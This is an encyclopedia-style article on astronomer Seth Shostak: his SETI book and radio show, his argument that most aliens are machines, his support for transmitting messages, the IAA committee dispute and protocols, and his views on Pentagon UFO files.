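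Shostak's best-known book, *Confessions of an Alien Hunter*, came out in March 2009, with another foreword by Drake. It opens with the false alarm of 1997 (Astroguyz's *Confessions of an Alien Hunter by Seth Shostak* (2009)), then turns to the history of ideas about other worlds (The Space Review's *Confessions of an Alien Hunter*). For centuries many educated people assumed that other planets were inhabited. In the twentieth century most scientists came to think that intelligent life was rare, because they kept finding no evidence of it.

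Shostak counters this with later findings from biology and astronomy. Microbes live in boiling springs, deep ocean trenches and Arctic ice, so life can survive in more kinds of place than scientists once assumed. Shostak told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the Milky Way has a trillion planets, and that if only one in a thousand is suitable for life, there are still a billion possible homes. He found it hard to believe that they were all "just sitting there doing nothing interesting". That is a reasonable hunch, but his figure counts only planets where life could exist, and if life begins on just one in a billion of those, we are alone in the Galaxy.

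The chapters on the search are partly memoir. In the 1970s, as a young researcher at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, Shostak pointed the telescope at nearby stars in the gaps between his galaxy observations, years before his search at Westerbork. Schirber (2009), in *Confessions Of An Alien Hunter*, quotes him comparing this to "feeding pocket change to a slot machine". Shostak also makes fun of the film *Contact* for showing Jodie Foster listening for aliens through earphones, because she would have needed tens of millions of pairs to follow every channel.

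Shostak says nobody has found a signal because astronomers have hardly looked, and he compares the part of the Galaxy they have examined to one grain of sand in a full dump truck. According to Cooper, Shostak estimates in *Confessions of an Alien Hunter* that even if the Galaxy has 10,000 civilisations, astronomers would have to search about ten million stars before they could expect to find one. This is ten times the figure he has given elsewhere. He also writes that the Allen Telescope Array could check "a million or more star systems" by 2030, which by the ten-million estimate would give it only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a civilisation.

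Shostak also deals with UFOs, abductions and crop circles, mostly through jokes. He doubts that aliens would leave messages in crops, since "wheat fields are poor memory storage devices" (Publishers Weekly's *Confessions of an Alien Hunter* (2009)). He expects that any aliens we hear from will be machines, and that news of contact will disturb people less than novelists suppose. John Walker, who reviewed the book at Fourmilab, agrees about the public's reaction. He points out that many people around 1900 accepted Percival Lowell's claim that Martians had built canals, and that this did not greatly change how they saw themselves.

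Shostak several times asks why anyone should spend a career on a search that may take generations, and answers that SETI is exploration on the scale of the European voyages around 1500. When critics suggest waiting for better technology, he replies that an adviser could have told Columbus to wait 500 years for an airliner, yet his wooden ships were just good enough. This is a good argument against waiting, but we know the ships were good enough only because there was land within their range, and nobody knows yet whether there is a transmitter within range of our telescopes.

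Marc Kaufman reviewed the book in the *Washington Post* in the month it came out, and most of the science writers and bloggers who wrote about it liked it. The reviewer at The Space Review, who had become discouraged after years of running SETI@home, was more hopeful after reading it that a signal would be found within twenty years. Brotherton (2009), an astronomer, still thought success in our lifetime was unlikely. He praised Shostak for showing how limited the searches had been and for explaining that astronomers might need years to build the equipment to study a weak signal properly.

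Reviewers had some reservations too. Brotherton advised readers who want details of how the searches work to look elsewhere. Schirber felt that Shostak weighs opposing views so carefully that he sometimes hides his own. Walker called the book an excellent look back at modern SETI, but if he could read only one book on the subject, he would choose *The Eerie Silence*, in which the physicist Paul Davies goes further into the history and rethinks what alien intelligence might be. He also found the Kindle edition's index "completely useless" because its entries do not link to the text.

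Brotherton and The Space Review both thought Shostak fair to people who believe in UFOs. A commenter on Brotherton's review disagreed, complaining that Shostak attacks caricatures and ignores the best UFO researchers.

### From *Are We Alone?* to *Big Picture Science*

The SETI Institute's *Big Picture Science* dates the start of Shostak's radio show to 2004, but the longer history in Big Picture Science's *About the Show* begins in 2002 and explains the difference. In 2002 Shostak and Bill Oxley started a call-in programme named *Are We Alone?*, which a handful of stations carried. They broadcast it from their living rooms, Shostak's in Mountain View and Oxley's in San Diego.

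The programme began in 2002, and the science journalist Molly Bentley joined as editor and executive producer in 2004. At about the same time, support from the NASA Astrobiology Institute allowed the team to build a studio and replace the calls with the present format of several recorded interviews on one theme. Oxley left in 2005, and in July 2011 the team renamed the programme *Big Picture Science*.

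Each episode lasts an hour. Bentley collects ideas, writes the first draft of the script, interviews guests and edits the sound. Shostak also interviews guests, edits the scripts and provides scientific expertise, while another producer mixes the show (Grinnell College's *Storyteller explains the big picture of science through radio show* (2019)). Gary Niederhoff, the senior producer, also performs comic voices, including Galileo and an egg.

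The team looks for subjects that seem unrelated and then works out how to link them. Derouin (2017), a geologist writing in *Geomedia*, sat in on a planning meeting and was soon suggesting puns herself. She describes an episode that moved from glaciers carving travel routes to the extinction of the dodo, which could not leave its island, and then to the changes humans have made to the planet. She enjoyed it but winced at the pronunciation of a couple of terms and wished a geologist had taken a larger part.

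About once a month the show runs a "Skeptic Check", an episode on critical thinking. Bentley told Derouin that a SETI Institute programme particularly needed these episodes, because people confuse listening for radio signals with taking calls about little green men. "To understand what science is, you have to understand what it is not," she said. Topics have included gluten and the place of science in elections. A May 2026 episode on Bigfoot and other undiscovered animals discussed a proposed law that could give Bigfoot official status (TuneIn's *Big Picture Science*).

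The last part of a three-part series on Hurricane Katrina, which the show first aired on 18 August 2025, is a good example of how an episode works. Its theme is the Mississippi, a river that engineers have altered from Minnesota to the Gulf of Mexico. The hosts ask whether New Orleans can keep up as climate change strains this system, or whether people will have to retreat. Big Picture Science (2025) lists six guests:

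- Boyce Upholt, a journalist who has written a book about the engineering of the river
- Nathaniel Rich, a writer who had argued in the *New York Times* that New Orleans has an advantage in an age of climate change
- Harriet Swift, who lives in the city
- Andrew Horowitz, a historian of Katrina
- Rashida Ferdinand, whose organisation oversees a wetland park in New Orleans
- Jason Day, a biologist who studies wetlands

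The episode's practical example is Ferdinand's wetland, a project to restore natural protection against hurricanes in the Lower Ninth Ward. Only Day is a working scientist, and the episode doesn't cover astronomy. This is no longer unusual for the show. None of its six episodes from early May to early June 2026 was about space; their subjects included allergies, pandemics, Chernobyl and the car.

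The Katrina series was nominated for a 2026 Webby, an award the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences gives for work on the internet. It competed in the category for podcast series and specials on news and politics but did not win (The Webby Awards' *Three part series*).

*Big Picture Science* aired on about 100 stations in 2017. By January 2019 it had 150 stations and around 250,000 listeners a week, and the SETI Institute now says it airs on more than 150. The show became independent of the Institute in January 2025, though Shostak remains the Institute's senior astronomer.

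Private donors and the NASA Astrobiology Institute funded the show while it was at the SETI Institute. It now takes donations through Journalism Funding Partners, a nonprofit, so that they are tax-deductible for American donors. It also carries advertising as part of the Airwave Media podcast network and offers subscribers early, ad-free episodes. A family foundation supports the Skeptic Check episodes.

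### Articles, talks, films and prizes

Shostak has written more than 600 popular articles on astronomy, technology, film and television, and gives about 70 talks a year, according to Codon Learning. In 2014 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Biographical Sketch* listed more than 400 articles and about 60 talks a year. He speaks to companies, schools and universities. He has lectured at Stanford and spent six years as a Distinguished Speaker for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (Edge).

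In 1999 Shostak recorded *The Search for Intelligent Life in Space*, a course of twelve half-hour lectures, for The Teaching Company. His 2012 TED talk is titled *ET is (probably) out there – get ready*.

Shostak has made films for decades, and broadcasters have used some of them. He also advised the makers of the 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still* on astrobiology, and showed its star, Keanu Reeves, how to write the Greek letter mu on a blackboard. He has appeared in many television documentaries, including the BBC's *Horizon* and the series *Ancient Aliens*, which promotes the idea that extraterrestrials visited early civilisations.

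The Astronomical Society of the Pacific gave Shostak its Klumpke-Roberts Award in 2004 for outstanding contributions to the public's understanding and appreciation of astronomy. The society gives the award to people rather than books, although World of Books lists it as a prize for *Cosmic Company*. In 2015 Wonderfest, a science organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, gave him its Carl Sagan Prize for Science Popularization, which goes to local researchers who explain science to the public.

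## Positions on alien minds, transmitting and UFO reports

### Machines as the likeliest aliens

One complaint about *Sharing the Universe* in 1998 was that it speculated too much about artificial intelligence in space. Shostak later developed this speculation into an argument, which he presented at an astronautics congress in South Korea as *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009) and published in the journal *Acta Astronautica* the next year. Astronomers mostly point their telescopes at stars that might have planets with liquid water and an atmosphere. Shostak thought this was a good way to find biology, but wrote that anyone looking for intelligence there may be chasing "a very short-lived prey".

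The argument is about timing. As Wall (2016) reported in *Electronic E.T.*, Shostak told an audience in San Francisco that humans invented radio in about 1900 and the computer in 1945. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects machines to overtake human intelligence in 2045. Shostak said it hardly matters if this takes until 2250, which is still within a few centuries of radio. We can't hear a society until it has radio, and within a few centuries it has built its machine successors. If those machines last, they will be in charge for nearly all of the time in which we could pick up a signal.

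Shostak expects intelligent machines to last and to improve quickly, since each machine can design a better one, while Darwinian evolution depends on random variation. He thinks people will first merge with their machines and then drop the biological part. He compared this to putting an engine in a horse to get a faster horse, and eventually deciding to build a Maserati.

In *Seeking Intelligence Far Beyond Our Own* (2012), Shostak also argued that if societies transmit for less than 1,000 years, very few are transmitting at any moment and a search will probably miss them all. A search that succeeds has therefore most likely found an old society, which has had time to build its successors.

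The strength of this argument depends on how many societies build thinking machines. Suppose a society has radio for 200 years before it builds them, and the machines then transmit for 10,000. If every society does this, machines account for 98 per cent of all transmitting time. If only one in ten does, and the other nine stay biological for the same 10,200 years, the machines' share drops to about 10 per cent. Shostak states the premise openly in a 2017 editorial for the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, *Introduction: the true nature of aliens*, where he draws his conclusion only by "assuming that something similar happens to other technological societies". Our own species is the only evidence for that assumption. The machines must also send something we can detect, and nobody knows why they would.

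Critics have challenged a different premise. One objection, which appears in Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*, is that machines can be only as smart as their designers. This seems the weaker objection, because chess programs have long beaten the people who wrote them.

Shostak expects the same succession on Earth. In *Could this be humanity's last century?* (2016), he predicted that before 2100 people would build machines that could do the thinking in any white-collar job, "including all the ones at the top". He also expected parents to redesign their children genetically and large numbers of people to live in orbit, but thinking machines would replace our descendants rather than just alter them. People might carry on by uploading their minds, though the result would no longer be *Homo sapiens*. He called all this "not necessarily bad".

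Shostak's claim in that essay that the hardware for human-level intelligence could already fit in an iPad is shaky. He notes that a transistor is hundreds of times smaller than a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, but a brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and a tablet's processor at the time had a few billion transistors. His timing argument still holds, since it allows centuries.

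If Shostak is right about aliens being machines, astronomers are looking in the wrong places, or at least in too few. Machines don't need water and can leave their home planet, so they might settle wherever energy and matter are plentiful, such as near hot young stars or at the centre of the Galaxy, which Shostak had searched from Westerbork in 1981. He has also suggested looking along the line between two such places, in case machines at each end are communicating. He would still search habitable planets, but proposed spending "at least a few percent of our time" on the alternatives, as quoted by Gizmodo.

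He admitted to Inverse that deciding where to point the antennas then "becomes a very hard problem", because the machines could be anywhere in space. This is also a problem for his forecast of a detection, because the number of suitable stars examined matters much less if most transmitters are elsewhere.

Others share Shostak's view. The astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Paul Davies chaired the 2015 symposium on post-biological intelligence that his editorial introduces. An essay in Scientific American makes much the same case, describing organic intelligence of our level as perhaps "just a brief phase".

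### Whether to transmit

An essay in Nautilus draws an uncomfortable conclusion from machine aliens. If we couldn't predict or control the goals of a superintelligence built on Earth, contact with an alien one might be more dangerous than contact with a living species. Shostak doesn't share the worry. He supports active SETI, which means deliberately transmitting messages to possible civilisations instead of only listening. (Critics usually call it METI, for messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence.)

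The dispute drew wide attention in February 2015 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Jose. At a press briefing, Shostak and Douglas Vakoch, a psychologist at the SETI Institute, supported transmitting, while the science fiction writer David Brin opposed it. Jill Tarter, who was neutral, organised the symposium that followed (HeraldNet's *Should Earth try dialing out for E.T?*). The advocates wanted to use the powerful transmitter at Arecibo to send repeated signals to hundreds of stars within about 82 light-years. Vakoch favoured a humble message about the difficulties humanity faces, and Shostak wanted to send the entire internet. The Institute had no immediate plan to send either.

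Later that year Shostak put the case to a general audience in a *New York Times* article, "Should We Keep a Low Profile in Space?" He argued mainly that Earth's existing signals already reveal us, a point he has made in several other places. *Earth Calling the Cosmos* argues that aliens can threaten us only if they can travel here or send weapons. Any aliens able to do that would be far ahead of us technically, and so would presumably have had large antennas for a long time. They could therefore pick up the television, radio and radar signals we have been leaking since the Second World War. At San Jose he said that any society able to "ruin our whole day by incinerating the planet" knows about us already (Dyer, in *The risks of extraterrestrial contact*).

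A deliberate message can be much stronger than the television and other signals that leak from Earth, so it might reach a society that would otherwise have missed us. Shostak answered this objection in 2010 in *It's too late to worry that the aliens will find us*, after the physicist Stephen Hawking warned against contact. He wrote that only a society near our own level could detect the message but miss the television signals, and that such a society is no threat.

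Brin rejects this premise in *Shouting At the Cosmos*, writing that television and even military radar fade below the background noise "within just a few light years", and that Shostak had shown this in an earlier paper. According to another article in Nautilus, Shostak estimates that an antenna the size of Chicago could detect our leaked signals from a few hundred light-years away.

Both can be right, because they have different antennas in mind. Suppose a dish like Arecibo's, 305 metres across, can detect our radio leakage out to 5 light-years. Signals weaken with the square of distance, so the collecting area needed grows with the square of distance too. An antenna the size of Chicago, about 600 square kilometres, would have roughly 8,000 times the dish's area and reach about 90 times as far, or 450 light-years. The argument then depends on whether dangerous aliens would have built an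 antenna that large, which seems likely enough if they can cross interstellar space.

But aliens able to detect Earth may not have done so, because they would have to point an antenna this way and search the right frequencies. Our own astronomers have examined almost none of the Galaxy, and aliens may have done no better. A strong, repeating signal aimed straight at them would improve their chances, which is the reason for sending one. Brin makes a similar point when he asks what people who transmit hope to achieve if it is already too late to hide. Shostak would presumably answer that a message, unlike a stray television programme, invites a reply. That is a fair answer, but in giving it he would concede that transmitting might change how aliens behave.

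Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, support Shostak on past messages. They found that these were brief and much harder to detect than Earth's ordinary radio traffic. The strongest military and astronomical radars are several orders of magnitude brighter than the messages. This finding would not have applied to a sustained campaign from Arecibo.

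Shostak also thinks silence would be a heavy burden, because people would have to maintain it for as long as the species lasts. They might have to limit signals to future colonies elsewhere in the solar system, since some of the beam would continue into deep space, and stop using radar to track comets that could hit the Earth. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban on powerful transmissions, but it has little force against a rule covering only deliberate messages to aliens, since nobody needs those to communicate with Mars or track a comet.

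In *Are transmissions to space dangerous?* (2012), Shostak reasons that advanced aliens will also assume that others can detect their leakage. They would then have less reason to build beacons, so SETI astronomers may be wrong to expect any.

Many critics want consultation more than silence. Brin says he has never objected to transmitting as such, only to doing it before historians, biologists and others have discussed it in public. He points out that biologists have paused some experiments for such discussions without lasting harm. A group of critics argued in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) that transmitting isn't scientific exploration and that the important question is who gets to decide. Shostak called international consultation about the content of messages "an uncertain policy at best" in *Sending Signals Into Space* (2014), and Vakoch considers it almost impossible to enforce. Vakoch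 is probably right, but Brin was asking for a voluntary pause, and people can hold a discussion without the power to enforce its outcome.

### The committee and its rules

For about ten years Shostak was also in charge of the body that discussed these rules. He became chair of the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics in 2003, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. By 2014 Claudio Maccone had succeeded him, and the International Academy of Astronautics listed Shostak as a member emeritus. The committee's rules are voluntary. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, trace their history:

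| Year | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Declaration on activities after a detection | Checking a signal, announcing it, and consulting internationally before any reply |
| 1995 | Draft declaration on sending communications | Whether and how to reply; presented to a United Nations committee in 2000 with the 1989 text |
| 2010 | Declaration on the conduct of the search | A shorter version of the 1989 rules, written mainly for radio searches |
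| 2026 | Update of the 2010 declaration | Any sign of technology, social media, researchers' safety, and no reply before consultation |

The committee split over a revision of the 1995 draft. According to Brin, a subcommittee led by Michael Michaud, a retired American diplomat, had agreed to ask anyone with a radio telescope to discuss their plans openly before making Earth much more visible. Then several members, including Shostak, "abruptly balked" and had the request removed. Michaud resigned in protest at what Brin calls closed and apparently stage-managed meetings, as did John Billingham, the committee's first chair and a former head of NASA's SETI programme. Brin left too, and in *SETI, METI… and Assessing Risk like Adults* (2013) he also lists the physicist James Benford among those who resigned.

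Brin was on the losing side, so his account of people's motives needs some caution. But Shostak confirms the main event. He wrote in 2010 that the group had argued for three years and had rejected a ban on transmissions, and that "it was the right decision". The two men disagree about what the group rejected. Shostak describes an attempt to "proscribe any broadcasts to aliens", while Brin describes a request to talk first. If Brin has the wording right, most of Shostak's published arguments oppose something stricter than his colleagues had proposed. Brin also accused Shostak and Tarter of protecting people who wanted to transmit, such as the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev. Shostak denied it, saying he simply saw no clear criteria for regulating transmissions (Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?*).

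The Academy ratified the latest version on 1 June 2026 (Astronomy's *The real disclosure day*). Its press release, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), says that replying to a confirmed detection is a decision for all of humanity and that nobody should reply before consultations through a body such as the United Nations. It also says that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. The drafters invited about that many people to comment in August 2025, and 30 of them filled in the form. Over 70 per cent of those 30 rated the draft at 8 or more out of 10.

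According to a footnote in the September 2025 draft of the new rules, the declaration doesn't cover messages sent before any detection, so it doesn't settle the old dispute over the kind of transmission Shostak defended at San Jose. The organisers of the October 2026 congress in Türkiye scheduled the presentation of the rules as the John Billingham lecture, named after one of the men who had resigned (Denning, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *A New Version of the SETI Protocols*).

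### UFO reports and government secrecy

The same draft excludes unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the US government's current term for UFOs. Shostak also keeps the two subjects apart. He doesn't doubt that aliens exist, but doesn't think any have visited Earth.

He explained his reasons in November 2026, after the Pentagon had spent six months publishing its files on the subject. The first release, on 8 May, contained 162 photos, videos and documents (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Releases UFO Files for Americans to Decide What's Real*, 2026), and by 23 October the archive held 478 files. In the report that attracted the most attention, two federal agents described a black triangle about three miles away, nine to 15 feet across and one or two feet thick. They said it hovered over a ridge for 20 seconds and then shot into a canyon.

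Shostak told Garkoti that he didn't know what the object was. He called the triangular shape "really something new" and not very practical for a rocket, but people in Belgium reported many black triangles in 1989 and 1990. The agents' own figures are a better reason for caution. At three miles, an object 15 feet wide looks about a tenth as wide as the Moon, and a thickness of two feet is too small to see with the naked eye. Unless the agents had binoculars or a camera, they must have guessed some of the dimensions.

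His main reason is that most reports have ordinary causes. He said that most supposed alien craft in the United States are rockets or satellites. Garkoti (2026), in *'Most UFO sightings can be explained'*, adds that more than 11,000 Starlink satellites were in orbit that month, and that people also mistake the planet Venus for a craft. These explanations count as evidence because investigators can compare a sighting with the known position of a satellite or planet, although Shostak didn't name the studies he had in mind. They don't account for the remaining cases, but they show that witnesses often misjudge what they see, so an unexplained case may only lack enough information.

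Shostak does not assume that every reported object is harmless. When the government published a report on UAP in 2021, he wrote that some videos might show foreign drones or hypersonic weapons, which "should cause insomnia for Pentagon brass" (SETI Institute (2021)).

Shostak also blames film and television, saying people have seen so many aliens on screen that they are "kind of conditioned" to use them to explain anything strange in the sky. This is a plausible hypothesis about how people interpret a sighting, but it doesn't establish what was in the sky. *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously* (Kluger, 2026) opens with a case from August 1948, in which two Minnesota boys, aged 8 and 10, described a grey disc two feet across that landed between them, whistled like a kettle and flew off around the telephone wires. Hollywood's best-known saucers came later, but newspapers had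 made "flying saucers" famous in 1947, after a sighting near Mount Rainier, so the boys could have picked up the idea without seeing it in a film.

Another of his reasons is distance. A planet 10 light-years away is about 100 trillion kilometres away, and Shostak told Garkoti that its inhabitants would have little to do with us. That argument holds for living travellers, but in an essay that IFLScience quotes, he argued that machines "won't complain" about tens of thousands of years in a spaceship and need neither food nor a return ticket. If most aliens are machines, as he believes, distance alone can't rule out a visit.

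Shostak's argument that the government could not hide evidence of aliens is a good reason to think such a secret unlikely, but it is a judgement and well short of proof. "I used to work for the government," he told Garkoti, adding that officials "couldn't keep anything like that secret" and that the presence of aliens would be all over the news. His best example elsewhere, the false alarm of 1997, happened at a civilian observatory where nobody was trying to hide anything. However, the US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. But hiding alien craft for eighty years, through many changes of government, would be far harder, and the columnist Ross Douthat has doubted the story on similar grounds (Bateman (2023)).

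Some former intelligence officials allege such a secret. David Grusch, who had served on a Pentagon task force on UAP, told a House committee under oath in 2023 that the government had a hidden programme concerned with crashed craft. He said he had interviewed more than 40 people about it. Luis Elizondo, another former official, has also alleged that the government is hiding evidence from Congress. Such testimony deserves investigation, since lying to Congress is a crime and Grusch described people whom investigators could question. But according to an article that members of a web forum discuss in *The Paranormalization of the Plastic Bag*, he offered no photographs and nothing he had seen himself, and he would not name his sources in public. His sources may have been sincere but mistaken about what a secret programme held.

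Bateman noticed that most professional commentators on the hearing cared more about whether a department had lied to Congress than about whether aliens exist. A department could well have lied about a secret programme that never had anything alien in it.

The Pentagon office that investigates UAP reported in 2024 on hundreds of new incidents and found no evidence that the government had ever confirmed a sighting of alien technology (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs*). This won't persuade anyone who suspects the Pentagon of hiding the evidence. The released files are a slightly better test, although the Pentagon chose those too. Experts who looked at the first batch told Scientific American that it held "nothing unexpected" (*The Pentagon just started releasing UFO files*). The batch of 20 November 2026 included a contractor's plans for an underground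 vault to hold "exotic material or tissue", but the contractor had none and was still looking for some (CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"*).
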